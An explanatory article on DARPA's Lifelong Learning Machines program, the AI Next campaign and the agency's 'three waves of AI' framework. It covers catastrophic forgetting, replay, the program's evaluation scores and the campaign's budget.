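# DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines program, the AI Next campaign and the "third wave" of AI

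## What did DARPA mean by a third wave of AI?

Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense. DARPA announced it in 2017 to develop AI that keeps learning while in use without losing its earlier skills. In September 2018 the agency grouped its new and existing AI research into AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion. DARPA officials explained both L2M and AI Next with the same short history of AI, which had three waves. First-wave systems followed rules that experts wrote by hand, and second-wave systems learned statistical patterns from large sets of data. Third-wave systems, still mostly a hope, would understand their situation and adapt to it.

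### The agency and its program managers

The US government set up DARPA in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, and DARPA still describes its mission as creating and preventing technological surprise. It has no laboratories of its own. It pays universities and companies to do the research, according to the National Press Foundation's *An Inside Look at the Agency Funding the Pentagon's Next-Generation Technology*. *DARPA S&T Program* (Urban, 2016) lists 201 staff, including 98 program managers, about 250 programs, and a budget of about $3 billion a year. DARPA's 2026 budget is $4.3 billion.

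A DARPA program manager serves for about four years, defines a line of research and directs the outside teams that carry it out. "Everyone is on a clock at DARPA," Matt Turek, a deputy office director, said in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), adding that ideas come from the bottom up. The managers work in six technical offices. One of these, the Information Innovation Office (I2O), produced the three-wave scheme. Its staff focused on software and algorithms, Federal Times' *What is the I2O and how does it fit in* (2015) reported. (DARPA restored the office's 1960s name, the Information Processing Techniques Office, in 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Why DARPA just renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices* (2026).) The director of such an office oversees dozens of programs that different people proposed for different reasons, and needs a way to describe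 them as a whole.

### How people train a neural network

Neural networks are central to the second wave, and understanding DARPA's complaint about them requires some idea of how they learn. Defense Media Network's *DARPA and the Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* uses the example of a network that recognises pets. The network consists of layers of nodes joined by links, and each link has a weight, a number that sets how strongly a signal passes along it. The weights start out random. Researchers show the network a photograph labelled "dog". Signals run from the input nodes, one for each part of the photograph, through the layers to the output nodes, one for each kind of pet. The output node that fires most strongly gives the answer. If the answer is wrong, the training algorithm works backward through the layers and changes each weight slightly, a procedure called backpropagation. The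 process repeats with more photographs until the network can also recognise dogs that were not in any of them.

At that point engineers normally fix the weights and put the network to work. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) reports that, by one estimate, training a model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 takes about 50 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, while a query to ChatGPT takes about 2 watt-hours, so training uses as much energy as about 25 billion queries. Learning on that scale happens once, before delivery. A network with fixed weights may handle something new in the field well or badly, but it keeps nothing from the experience until engineers train it again.

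### Where the scheme came from

John Launchbury, a computer scientist who had worked on programming languages and founded the software company Galois, joined DARPA in 2014 and became director of I2O in September 2015. In a talk abstract on Galois' page *John Launchbury* (2023), he recalls that he began speaking of three waves in 2015 because he wanted a framework for the burst of progress in machine learning and a way to put his office's research portfolio into context.

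DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar, took up the scheme. Her undated slides, *Powerful But Limited*, show the same three waves that Launchbury later made famous. They date from between March 2016, when Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot included in the slides, and January 2017, when Prabhakar left the agency. Defense One's *Pentagon research chief* reported that she made the same argument at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, on 2 May 2016. The wider public learned of the scheme through a video of Launchbury's, which Lifeboat Foundation's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) shared on 22 February. By 1 March, Opus Research, a firm of industry analysts, was applying the scheme to commercial voice assistants in *DARPA's Latest Take on AI Illuminates the Course of Intelligent Assistance* (2017).

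### Three waves on four measures

Prabhakar and Launchbury treated intelligence as an ability to process information and divided that ability into four parts. Perceiving means taking in rich and subtle information from the world. Learning happens within an environment. Abstracting means creating new meanings or, in Launchbury's version, taking knowledge found at one level and applying it at another. Reasoning is used to plan and decide. The table follows their ratings, and its last column shows what they hoped for.

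| | First wave: handcrafted knowledge | Second wave: statistical learning | Third wave: contextual adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Poor | Strong | Strong, by way of a model of the situation |
| Learning | None | Strong, with large sets of data | Continues as new tasks arise |
| Abstracting | None | None to speak of | Some |
| Reasoning | Strong in narrow fields | Minimal | Strong |

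Launchbury's standard example of the first wave is tax software. In *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, the text of his talk published by Technica Curiosa, he describes how tax lawyers and accountants turn the tax code into rules, which a computer applies to one person's figures. The program reasons well about a wage statement but can't do anything else.

Rule-based systems failed outdoors in 2004, when DARPA offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could cross some 140 miles of desert and none got further than eight. According to Prabhakar's slides, the cars followed their satellite waypoints accurately but missed real obstacles and detected others that did not exist. Launchbury said they could not tell a rock from a shadow. A year later, five vehicles finished a slightly shorter and harder course. Their builders had switched to probabilistic methods that used sensor data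 to learn what the terrain looked like.

Launchbury explained the strength of such methods geometrically. If every pixel of a photograph is treated as a dimension, each photograph is a point in an enormous space. Photographs of one face form a clump, tangled up with the clumps of other faces. Each layer of a neural network stretches and squashes the space a little, and after about twenty layers the clumps are separate. Launchbury also called second-wave systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". A network can learn to separate the clumps without learning what a face is, and an engineer can study its calculations to find a tiny change that would push a picture across a boundary. In Launchbury's example, a vision system recognises a panda, but after a change invisible to people, it classifies the animal as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

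### Contextual adaptation and the handwritten digit

The third wave was meant to fix this. Launchbury defined it by "contextual adaptation", meaning that systems would, over time, build explanatory models of real-world phenomena, perceive the world in terms of those models, and use them to reason and decide. His best example was handwriting. He said engineers must give a second-wave system 50,000 or even 100,000 samples to train it to read digits, while a child may need only one or two. He proposed instead a system with a model of how the hand moves on the page.

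In rough outline, someone would show such a system how to form each digit, and it would store the movements. A nine might be a loop and then a tail, and a four might be a short stroke down, a stroke across, and a long stroke down through it. Given a smudged figure that could be either, the system would use its models of the two digits to calculate how closely each set of movements, with the usual wobble of a human hand, could reproduce the figure. It would then choose the digit that matched better.

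Statisticians would call this a generative model. Given an image *x*, the system estimates P(*x* | *d*), the probability that a person writing the digit *d* would have produced *x*. It then chooses the digit for which P(*x* | *d*) × P(*d*) is largest, where P(*d*) is how often that digit occurs. An ordinary classifier estimates P(*d* | *x*), the probability of the digit given the image, directly, without modeling how a hand moves a pen. The handwriting model needs few samples because it rules out in advance nearly all the shapes that a hand would never make. Its answers also come with a reason, such as that the image is a nine because drawing a loop and a tail would leave these marks.

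The example is a good one, but it leaves out two things. First, somebody had to know that pen strokes make digits and build that into the system, so part of the saving in data comes from handcrafted knowledge, as in the first wave. Launchbury wanted systems that would learn for themselves how to structure such a model, and conceded that this would take "a whole lot of work". Second, the system needs few samples to read a digit, but it does not adapt when the writing it encounters changes. Adaptation is clearer on Prabhakar's slides, where third-wave systems "learn and reason as they encounter new tasks and situations" and "continuous learning" is listed as a third-wave technology alongside explainable AI and causal models. The definition thus combined two goals, a better model of the world and learning during use, and a research team could achieve either without the other.

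### A meaning that moved

Later speakers defined the term in different ways. Prabhakar herself had told the Atlantic Council of machines that explain themselves, admit their limits, help people find causes and carry what they learn from one field to another. When DARPA (2018) announced AI Next, the text defined the third wave as contextual adaptation, but the subtitle used "contextual reasoning", as did the new director, Steven Walker. A month later, in *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, deputy director Peter Highnam (2018) summarized the three waves as describe, recognize and explain. By July 2019, DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare* (2019) was using "explain" to mean adding context and trust. John Everett of I2O preferred to speak of common sense. He asked the journalists of the National Press Foundation to imagine telling a household robot to "pick up the living room", an order that a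 person understands at once but that a machine taking it literally cannot carry out.

A machine can have some of these abilities without the others. It might explain its decisions very well but never learn anything after delivery, or adjust within seconds to a damaged wheel but be unable to explain how. A program on continual learning is a marginal case of third-wave research under Highnam's wording, but it is close to the center under Walker's description, because he spoke in an interview with Federal News Network of machines that learn and adapt as their environment changes.

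The definition also shifted from what a system does, which is adapt, to how it is built. Launchbury had ended his talk by saying that neither of the first two waves would suffice and that DARPA saw a need to bring them together. Many readers took this combination as the definition of the third wave. Sheth and Thirunarayan (2021), in *The Duality of Data and Knowledge Across the Three Waves of AI*, adopted DARPA's numbering and identified the third wave with "neuro-symbolic" systems, which join neural networks to explicit knowledge. William Scherlis, a later director of I2O, said in a statement reported by ExecutiveGov that the third wave uses elements of the first two. But a system that combines rules and statistics may or may not adapt, and one can test whether it does.

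### The scheme as history

The waves work better as names for kinds of technique than as periods. Highnam dated the first wave to the 1960s through the 1980s and the second from the 1990s. But a timeline from MIT Lincoln Laboratory lists a computer simulating neural networks in 1957, a program recognising handwritten characters in 1960, and convolutional networks, later used in much image recognition, in 1989. According to Defense Media Network, DARPA paid two teams in 1985 to build self-driving vehicles that used neural networks to find the edge of the road, though leaves and muddy tyre tracks confused them. Much of what changed around 2010 was the supply of labelled data and of graphics chips fast enough to run algorithms from the 1980s and 1990s. Rule-based techniques also remained in use. Launchbury credited first-wave techniques for the success of machines that hunted for software flaws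 in a 2016 DARPA contest.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) also describes three waves of AI, but its third wave runs from the 2010s to the present and consists of deep learning and big data, with large language models as the leading example.

The Conscious Entities blog post *Third Wave AI?* called the framework "a bit of a rhetorical trick" because it leaves out the dead ends and long funding slumps and makes the next wave look inevitable, so that people ask when it will come rather than whether it will. The criticism is fair, because the numbering puts a wave that had not yet happened in the same series as two that had, although Launchbury was candid about the work remaining.

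The same post questioned whether explanation was the right goal. Chess programs already find strategies too intricate for any person to follow, and requiring machines to think in ways people can understand might rule out such strategies. Another blogger's post, *DARPA three waves of AI* (2017), criticized Launchbury's example of a hypothetical third-wave system that says it sees a cat because of the ears, paws and fur. It argued that people who give this answer are composing a plausible story afterwards, not reporting what their visual cortex did. Turek acknowledged this in 2024, calling humans "post hoc explainers as well". Explanations can still be useful to a soldier or a doctor despite this objection, but a fluent list of features is poor evidence of how a system reached its answer.

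### Language models and the forecast

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 tested the scheme in a way its makers had not planned. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a vast quantity of text. In 2023 Launchbury used his three waves to explain these models and to temper what he called "many crazy claims" about them, though his abstract did not assign them to a wave. In DefenseScoop's *How DARPA's AI Forward program seeks 'new directions'* (2023), Turek placed them in the second wave and said he had not yet seen a successful example of the third. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) described them as the pinnacle of the second wave, and Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) also placed them in that wave.

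DARPA's verdict that second-wave systems have minimal reasoning and no way of carrying knowledge from one field to another has become hard to defend on the agency's own four measures. A single language model can translate a letter, write a computer program and summarise a contract. Developers have also trained models to work through a problem in written steps before answering. In his slides *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026), DARPA program manager Matthew Marge lists one of these reasoning models, DeepSeek R1, among the notable releases of 2025, and he credits commercial AI with solving complex problems and with high levels of autonomy.

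In-context learning looks much like the child learning from one or two examples. A user types three made-up words with their meanings into the prompt and asks the model to use them in a sentence, or shows it two invoices in the desired format and asks for a third. The model does the new task from the examples, and none of its weights change. Statistical learning also proved to be good at handling context, the word DARPA had reserved for the third wave. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) observes that models learned from data handle contextual subtleties better than systems of hand-written rules do.

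The case against counting these models as third-wave AI concerns what they learn in training. In his CSIS interview, Turek explained that believers in scaling think a network cannot keep getting better at predicting words unless it builds an underlying model of the world. If they are right, training has produced much of what Launchbury asked for. If the network instead relies on very rich correlations, it is still a second-wave system, however capable. Turek regarded the claim as a hypothesis and doubted that scaling guaranteed anything like human-level intelligence. Progress since 2024 has made doubts about how far scaling can go look weaker, but good answers alone do not show whether a network has built a model of the world.

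By Highnam's standard, the third wave has not arrived. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Turek, remarked that language models readily produce explanations of their own behavior, but that these often have nothing to do with the actual cause. Marge's slides from August 2026 still list opaque, "black box" decisions as a problem for national security.

If the third wave means combining machine learning with reasoning, it has partly arrived. DARPA's *CLARA* (2026), the page for a program on combining machine learning with automated reasoning, says that industry's dominant approach is already to attach reasoning components to a language model. DARPA objects that attaching them afterwards gives only weak assurance, and wants the two integrated from the start. According to a presentation for the same program (DARPA, 2026), machine learning applies broadly and converses well, but it makes errors and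 its results are hard to explain, while automated reasoning can be verified and explained but applies narrowly. Launchbury gave nearly the same diagnosis in 2017, though he framed it in terms of waves. DARPA was still using the label in December 2025, when Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for enabling technologies in artificial intelligence* (2025) described a DARPA call for proposals for "third-wave AI" to help people build and repair complex software.

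Launchbury predicted which abilities AI would gain better than he predicted how it would gain them. AI systems did learn to reason, transfer knowledge between fields and learn from a couple of examples, but largely because developers made second-wave systems bigger and trained them further, which he had thought would not be enough. In-context learning does not last, because the model is unchanged once the prompt is gone. A product can save notes and feed them back into later prompts, but this does not change the underlying network. According to Marge's slides, commercial AI can "adapt continuously", but when a company does this by retraining a model and releasing a new version, its engineers are adapting the model.

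## What was Lifelong Learning Machines, and did it fit the third wave?

DARPA designed L2M around learning during use, one of the third wave's two goals, and paid much less attention to the other, an explanatory model of the world. Most of the program's systems were neural networks, the main technique of the second wave. They became good at carrying skills over to new tasks, but most still lost some earlier skills.

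### The program and its two phases

DARPA announced L2M on 16 March 2017 as a four-year program under Hava Siegelmann, a computer scientist with a long-standing interest in how living things learn. In DARPA's *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017), she complained that engineers had to take a machine-learning system out of service and retrain it before it could handle a new kind of situation. DARPA issued the call for proposals on 12 April, according to *DARPA solicits information for new lifelong machine learning program* (Mishory, 2017). FedScoop's *DARPA wants to teach machines to handle new situations like ‘biological systems’* reported that DARPA ruled out research that would bring only incremental improvements.

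The program had two technical areas. Teams in the first built learning systems and ways to monitor them and limit how far they could adapt. Teams in the second studied learning in living things, including animals with simple brains and organisms with none, and looked for mechanisms engineers could copy.

DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (May 2018) named four of the teams. The group at the University of California, Irvine, planned to imitate how the brain divides memory between the hippocampus, which learns quickly, and the cortex, which learns slowly. Tufts University researchers were studying regeneration in animals such as salamanders to design robots that change their own structure. A University of Wyoming team wanted a system that would use context to pick out stored memories and recombine them. Hod Lipson's group at Columbia University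 had already trained a neural network to reproduce itself, which is difficult because the network changes as it learns. By March 2019 DARPA was funding 30 groups.

Ted Senator was running the program by October 2021, when the second phase was under way. DARPA's *New Opportunities for Lifelong Learning Machines* (2021) describes its purpose as building practical, complete systems. Five "system groups" combined components that separate teams had developed. The group led by HRL Laboratories, a research company in California, put eleven of these components into one driving system. HRL's contract ran from June 2018 to May 2022, according to its final report, *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)* (Pilly, 2022). DARPA's *L2M* page now lists the program as complete.

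### What DARPA asked for

The call for proposals asked for machines that learn continually as they operate and apply what they know to novel situations, in the summary that Wright (2017), in *DARPA Broad Agency Announcement*, gave researchers. Siegelmann, in *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)*, her slides from July 2018, broke this down into five core capabilities:

- Continual learning: the system learns while it works, even though the mix of data it receives keeps changing.
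- Adaptation to new tasks and circumstances: it uses old skills in new situations and does not forget them.
- Goal-driven perception: it selects what to attend to according to its mission.
- Selective plasticity: it balances stability against change and learns only when it should.
- Safety and monitoring: it continues to behave correctly as it changes.

One of her examples was a car that gets better at driving on snowy roads each time it does so. But a neural network that learns to drive on snow can get worse at other tasks.

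### Catastrophic forgetting and replay

A toy network shows why. Suppose it calculates how many seconds a self-driving car should stay behind the car in front. The first input, *x*₁, is 1 when there is a car ahead. The second, *x*₂, is 1 if the road is dry and 0 if it is wet. The network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, so the gap is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Both weights start at zero.

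Task A is driving on dry roads, where the right gap is 2 seconds. Both inputs are 1, so training raises the two weights equally until each is 1, and the network gives 1 + 1 = 2. Task B is driving on wet roads, where the right gap is 4 seconds. The second input is now 0, so training changes only the first weight, which rises from 1 to 4. The network now gives the right answer on wet roads, but on a dry road it gives 4 + 1 = 5 seconds instead of 2, because training on task B overwrote the first weight.

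The network had room for both tasks, because weights of 4 and −2 give the right answer on each. Training on wet roads alone can't find those weights, because no wet-road example shows that the dry-road answer is now wrong. *Biological underpinnings for lifelong learning machines* (Kudithipudi, Aguilar-Simon and colleagues, 2022) likewise attributes forgetting in real networks to rewriting rather than a shortage of memory.

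In replay, engineers supply the missing information by mixing the dry-road example back in, and training corrects the network on each example in turn. The first dry-road example lowers both weights by 1.5, to 2.5 and −0.5. The next wet-road example returns the first weight to 4, and the dry-road answer is now 3.5 seconds. Each round halves the dry-road error, from 3 seconds to 1.5 to 0.75, and the weights approach 4 and −2.

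Brains appear to do something similar. While a rodent sleeps, cells in its hippocampus fire again in the same order as when it was exploring. Besides replay, Kudithipudi and colleagues list two engineering remedies: adding new parts to the network for new tasks and penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for old ones.

A machine that stores every old example for replay needs more and more storage. It can instead learn to generate imitations of those examples. In *Continual Learning Using World Models for Pseudo-Rehearsal* (2019), Ketz, Kolouri and Pilly tried this at HRL with three Atari video games. One network learned to predict what would happen next in a game, and another learned to choose moves. Before starting on a new game, the researchers saved copies of both networks and used the copies to generate imaginary stretches of the earlier games. They then trained the networks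 on a mixture of imaginary and real play, without labels identifying the game.

Pilly (2019), in *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)*, reported that over a series of six games, the error in predicting the next frame of old games rose by 134% without replay and by less than 2% with it. This is strong evidence that generated memories can protect a network's predictions, though the ability to predict a game's next frame is easier to preserve than the ability to play it well. In the three-game experiment, the researchers had also trained the image compressor on frames from all the games beforehand, so it never had to learn them one after another.

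### A leg that taught itself to move

The program's best-known experiment used a robotic leg with two joints and three motor-driven tendons, which Marjaninejad, Urbina-Meléndez and colleagues (2019) built at the University of Southern California (USC) and described in *Autonomous functional movements in a tendon-driven limb via limited experience*. Such legs are hard to control because several combinations of tendon tension can produce the same movement, and pulling one tendon may move both joints.

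The preprint *Autonomous Functional Locomotion in a Tendon-Driven Limb via Limited Experience* (2018) describes the method. For five minutes the computer sent random currents to the motors while sensors recorded how the joints moved. From these data, a neural network learned which currents would produce a desired movement. The algorithm then chose ten points that defined a cycle of movement, and the leg repeated the cycle twenty times on a treadmill. The reward was the distance the belt moved. The algorithm tried random cycles until one moved the belt 64 mm, then made smaller changes to the best cycle so far for up to fifteen more attempts. After every attempt, the researchers retrained the network on all the data collected so far.

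All fifteen runs passed 64 mm. The median best distance was 188 mm, or about 9 mm a step, and the best run reached 427 mm. In a second test, the leg practiced 30 random movements in the air, and the researchers then stopped updating the network and tested it on 30 new ones. The median error was 75% lower than that of a network trained only on the five minutes of random movement.

The leg learned quickly on hardware, and its practice helped with new movements. However, the experiment provides little evidence about forgetting, because the researchers kept all the data and retrained on all of it each time. This is the simplest form of replay, and it works when the data come from a few minutes of movement. DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019) also credited the leg with recovering after its balance was disturbed, but a carriage held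 the leg up in the preprint's treadmill tests.

### Five measures and their scores

DARPA needed a way to assess systems that did quite different things. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes the program-wide evaluation. Each system trained in a series of blocks, one task per block. After each block, the evaluators froze the system's weights and tested it on all the tasks. In the formulas below, *P*(*n*, *t*) is the score on task *t* in the test after block *n*. A "specialist" is a similar system trained on only one task.

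| Measure | Formula for task *t* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | *P*(*n*, *t*) − *P*(*m*, *t*), where *m* is the last block of training on *t* | 0 |
| Forward transfer | *P*(*n*, *t*) / *P*(*n* − 1, *t*), where block *n* taught another task and *t* is still to come | 1 |
| Backward transfer | *P*(*n*, *t*) / *P*(*n* − 1, *t*), where block *n* taught another task and *t* came earlier | 1 |
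| Relative performance | System's total score during training on *t* / specialist's total score | 1 |
| Sample efficiency | (*S* / *S*ₛ) × (*N*ₛ / *N*), where *S* is the system's peak score, *N* is the amount of experience it took to reach it, and *S*ₛ and *N*ₛ are the specialist's figures | 1 |

The evaluators averaged each measure over the tasks. If a system scores 80 on its first task and 60 on that task after learning a second, its performance maintenance is −20 and its backward transfer is 0.75.

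The next table gives average scores for the main or latest version of each group's system. A "condensed" series gave each task one long block of training, while a "dispersed" series split the same training into shorter blocks in shuffled order. SRI's "alternating" series also switched back and forth between tasks.

| Group and test | Maintenance | Forward transfer | Backward transfer | Relative performance | Sample efficiency |
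|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania, recognising household objects | −0.44 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.94 | 1.61 |
| University of Pennsylvania, finding objects in a home | 4.4 | 3.11 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Teledyne, recognising objects from a drone | 0.56 | 11.69 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 2.74 |
| HRL, driving, condensed | −0.24 | 10.02 | 1.19 | 2.49 | 10.02 |
| HRL, driving, dispersed | −2.21 | 10.71 | 1.10 | 1.85 | 6.25 |
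| Argonne National Laboratory, exploration game | −4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| SRI International, StarCraft II, condensed | −3.05 | 1.42 | 1.0 | 1.17 | 16.18 |
| SRI International, StarCraft II, alternating | −6.13 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 5.89 |

Forgetting was the systems' weak point. Of the 18 configurations Baker and colleagues tested, only 3 met the threshold for performance maintenance, while 13 met the threshold for forward transfer. They give the total as 52 passes out of 90 in one place and 45 out of 85 in another, both a little over half.

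The maintenance threshold was strict because any average loss counted as a failure. HRL's score of −0.24 in the condensed series is close to zero, and scores varied so much between runs that the system may not have forgotten anything. The University of Pennsylvania's first object-finding system scored −60.1. After the team switched to a method that separates shared knowledge from knowledge specific to one task, the score rose to −14.0 and then to 4.4. *Adaptive Learning Through Active Neuromodulation (ALAN)* (Aguilar-Simon, Brna and colleagues, 2022) reports that Teledyne's system met one threshold at its first evaluation and all five at its fourth.

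The forward transfer scores are less impressive than they look. Each is the ratio of two test results on a task the system has not yet trained on, and the earlier result may be close to zero. A score of 10 can therefore mean that performance rose from very poor to somewhat less poor. Four of SRI's six task variants were similar combat games, and the team expected even an ordinary learner to show high transfer on them. HRL's final report, which covers a later evaluation, claims a 3.5-fold improvement in forward transfer and about 25% better performance than specialists. Both figures are well below those in the table, so the ratios evidently depend a good deal on the test.

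Protecting old skills also had drawbacks, and sometimes it unexpectedly reduced maintenance. HRL's system penalized changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. When the team cut this penalty to a tenth in the dispersed series, maintenance improved from −2.73 to 0.26, while sample efficiency fell from 7.07 to 3.23. Maintenance probably improved because the strong penalty had been preserving skills the system had only half learned. Teledyne found that removing a component meant to consolidate memory raised maintenance from 0.56 to 1.68 but reduced forward transfer from 11.69 to 10.47.

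The evaluation left two of the program's requirements largely untested. Systems were supposed to keep learning for an arbitrarily long time with limited memory and computing power, but each group's tests used about three basic tasks, some with variants, and did not measure the computing resources the systems used. The evaluators also dropped a measure of how fast a system regains a lost skill, in part because some systems never did. All five groups ran these tests in simulators.

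### Third wave, or more of the second?

L2M closely matches the third wave on learning, since Siegelmann's first two capabilities amount to the "continuous learning" on Prabhakar's earlier slides. L2M also made some progress toward abstraction, in the sense of reusing knowledge in a new setting. SRI's system built up a set of simple skills and treated each new task as a blend of them, so a new combat game might draw mostly on skills from earlier combat and only slightly on those from collecting resources.

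The program fit Launchbury's definition much less well on explanatory models, the core of that definition, because none of the five capabilities requires one. Some teams built models anyway. Lipson's group at Columbia worked on robots that learn a simulation of their own body, reuse it for new tasks and revise it after damage, which is close to what Launchbury described. HRL's game-predicting network also modeled its surroundings, but it mainly generated examples for replay and could not produce explanations of why something happened.

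Reasoning and natural communication with people, which DARPA also hoped for in the third wave, appear neither among the five capabilities nor among the five measures. A system could have passed every L2M test without being able to explain a single decision. (One of Siegelmann's slides does label the Wyoming project "contextual adaptation", but there the phrase refers to a network that divides its memories into modules according to context.)

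Siegelmann and Launchbury used different criteria to separate old AI from new. Her slides describe rule-based systems and machine learning, the same two stages as his first two waves, but do not call them waves. In her view, both were "frozen" once preparation ended. The next generation would be machines whose inputs change their program as well as their output. A network that learns only statistical patterns would meet her criterion if it kept learning after deployment, but it would still need a model that explains what it perceives to meet Launchbury's.

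L2M's origins also weaken the idea that DARPA created it to carry out the three-wave scheme. The 2017 announcement does not mention a third wave. Siegelmann was then in the Microsystems Technology Office, which funds electronics, not in Launchbury's I2O, where DARPA placed her by 2019. A DARPA spokesman told FedScoop that L2M belonged to the "hardware side" of the agency's AI work because it sought new circuit designs.

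L2M is better described as an extension of the second wave toward a third-wave goal. Someone who defines the third wave purely by behavior could reasonably object that the technique doesn't matter if a system adapts, and the transfer scores give this view some support. But in the same evaluation, adapting still conflicted with retaining what had been learned in most of the systems, so even on this view L2M had reached only part of its goal.

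### Continual learning in 2025 and 2026

In 2022, Kudithipudi and colleagues, including Siegelmann, called lifelong learning largely unsolved. Language models have since made part of the problem less pressing. A model trained on a vast range of text encounters fewer entirely new situations, and it can handle many of the rest through in-context learning, without overwriting anything in the network.

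When developers train a finished model further, the new material can still damage its earlier abilities. They use the same kinds of remedies as the L2M researchers, such as mixing older material in with the new, or leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of additional ones. Work on robots that learn from their own movements has also continued, and by 2025 the USC laboratory had moved on to four-legged robots. But continuously changing a network's own weights while it is in use, as DARPA wanted, is still mainly research.

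## What was AI Next, and how was Lifelong Learning Machines counted in it?

DARPA's director, Steven Walker, announced AI Next on 7 September 2018 at a conference for the agency's sixtieth anniversary, when L2M was eighteen months old. The campaign was a label for a large group of programs, many of them already running. L2M almost certainly counted as one of them, but DARPA's main descriptions of the campaign do not name it, and in budget terms it was a small and oddly placed part of the campaign.

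### Five areas of work

Walker gave the campaign three tasks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence* (2018). DARPA would center its AI research on contextual reasoning, which he called the third wave, and would apply current and emerging AI to pressing security problems. It would also study how existing AI works internally, so that engineers could guarantee a system's performance where lives depended on it. Walker credited his deputy, Peter Highnam, with leading the campaign.

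The campaign's web page, DARPA's *AI Next Campaign*, sorts the work into five areas:

- New capabilities: using AI in other research, such as analyzing cyberattacks, detecting faked images and controlling prosthetic limbs, and automating slow office work at the Department of Defense.
- Robust AI: finding out how and when AI systems fail.
- Adversarial AI: protecting machine learning against inputs altered to fool it, corrupted training data and attacks on its software.
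- High-performance AI: getting more computing out of less electricity, and training systems on far fewer labeled examples.
- Next-generation AI: building systems that explain their actions and reason with common sense.

Next-generation AI is the only area that is mainly about a new kind of machine. The others would mostly make second-wave systems more robust, cheaper or more widely used. Office automation was the most practical part of the plan. The challenges in Highnam's October 2018 slides include granting a security clearance in a week and approving a software system in a day, and DARPA thought existing technology might be enough to automate such approvals.

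Highnam acknowledged this balance in July 2019, when he told reporters that AI Next had three thrusts: making second-wave AI more robust, applying it aggressively to new uses and exploring the third wave. "We haven't completed the second wave of technologies," he said, as DSIAC reported. DARPA had been less careful in a November 2018 notice (DARPA, 2018), which presented the entire sum as an investment in programs "to create the third wave of AI technologies".

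### AI Exploration

DARPA called its AI Exploration awards a key component of the campaign, though it had launched them two months before the campaign, in July 2018. Ordinary DARPA programs take years, but AI Exploration researchers would start work within three months after DARPA announced a topic and then have 18 months to establish whether an idea was feasible. Each opportunity could receive up to $1 million, according to Defense One's *Inside the Pentagon's Plan to Make Computers ‘Collaborative Partners’* (2018). Valerie Browning, who directed DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, said the most promising projects could grow into full programs.

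DARPA announced the first topic, Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction, on 24 August 2018. It sought AI that could generate, test and refine its own hypotheses. With 18 months and $1 million, a team might find out whether a proposed method was hopeless, though it was unlikely to build an artificial scientist. Highnam's slides similarly describe the purpose as measuring risks so that DARPA could start new programs sooner.

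These awards cannot account for much of the $2 billion, since a hundred of them at the maximum price would have used 5% of it. DARPA renewed AI Exploration in August 2019 and continued it after AI Next.

### How many programs?

In its announcement, DARPA counted more than 20 programs advancing AI and more than 60 applying it. The total matches the 80 AI-related programs, out of about 250 at the agency, that Walker mentioned in his speech. By November the number applying AI had become "over 50". On 12 March 2019 Highnam (2019) told a Senate subcommittee, in *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, that more than 24 programs were advancing AI and more than 55 were applying it. A later passage in the same testimony, almost identical to the campaign's web page, still gives the number applying AI as more than 60.

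These differences are too small to mean much, because programs begin and end throughout the year and someone has to judge whether a radio project with some machine learning in it is "applying AI". The sources disagree more seriously about which of these programs made up AI Next. Mobility Engineering's *DARPA Invests Big in Its AI Portfolio* counted only the 20 or so that were advancing AI. Walker had described the campaign as all of the agency's AI investments, which suggests 80. DARPA's *AI Next*, a later summary page, gives "some 50 new and existing programs" without explaining the number. It may combine the 24 with programs that DARPA started during the campaign.

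### What the $2 billion covered

One way to choose between these readings is to compare the campaign's total budget with the average cost of a DARPA program. Walker spoke of a "five-year, almost $2 billion plan", while DARPA promised "more than $2 billion" in its written announcement, without saying over how many years. Two billion dollars over five years is an average of $400 million a year. DARPA's total budget request for fiscal 2019 was $3.4 billion, or about $14 million for each of its 250 programs. At that rate, 80 programs would cost about $1.1 billion a year, or $5.4 billion over five years, while $400 million a year would pay for about 29 programs.

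So the $2 billion probably wasn't the full cost of every program that used AI, despite what Walker's phrase implied. DARPA probably counted all or nearly all of the spending on programs that advanced AI, but only a share, if any, of the spending on programs that applied it.

It is harder to establish how much of the money was new, because DARPA requests funds by project, and none of the projects in its two main requests for computing research bears the campaign's name. But each request compares the amount DARPA wanted for fiscal 2020 with the amount it had planned for that year before AI Next. The figure rose by $18.3 million in DARPA's *Defense Research Sciences* (2019), which covers basic research, and by $65.6 million in its *Information & Communications Technology* (2019), which covers applied research. DARPA attributes both increases to AI. Together they come to $84 million, about a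 fifth of the campaign's average annual funding. Other parts of the budget may contain further increases, and the basic research increase is net of some smaller cuts. Even so, most of the money for AI Next was probably already in DARPA's plans.

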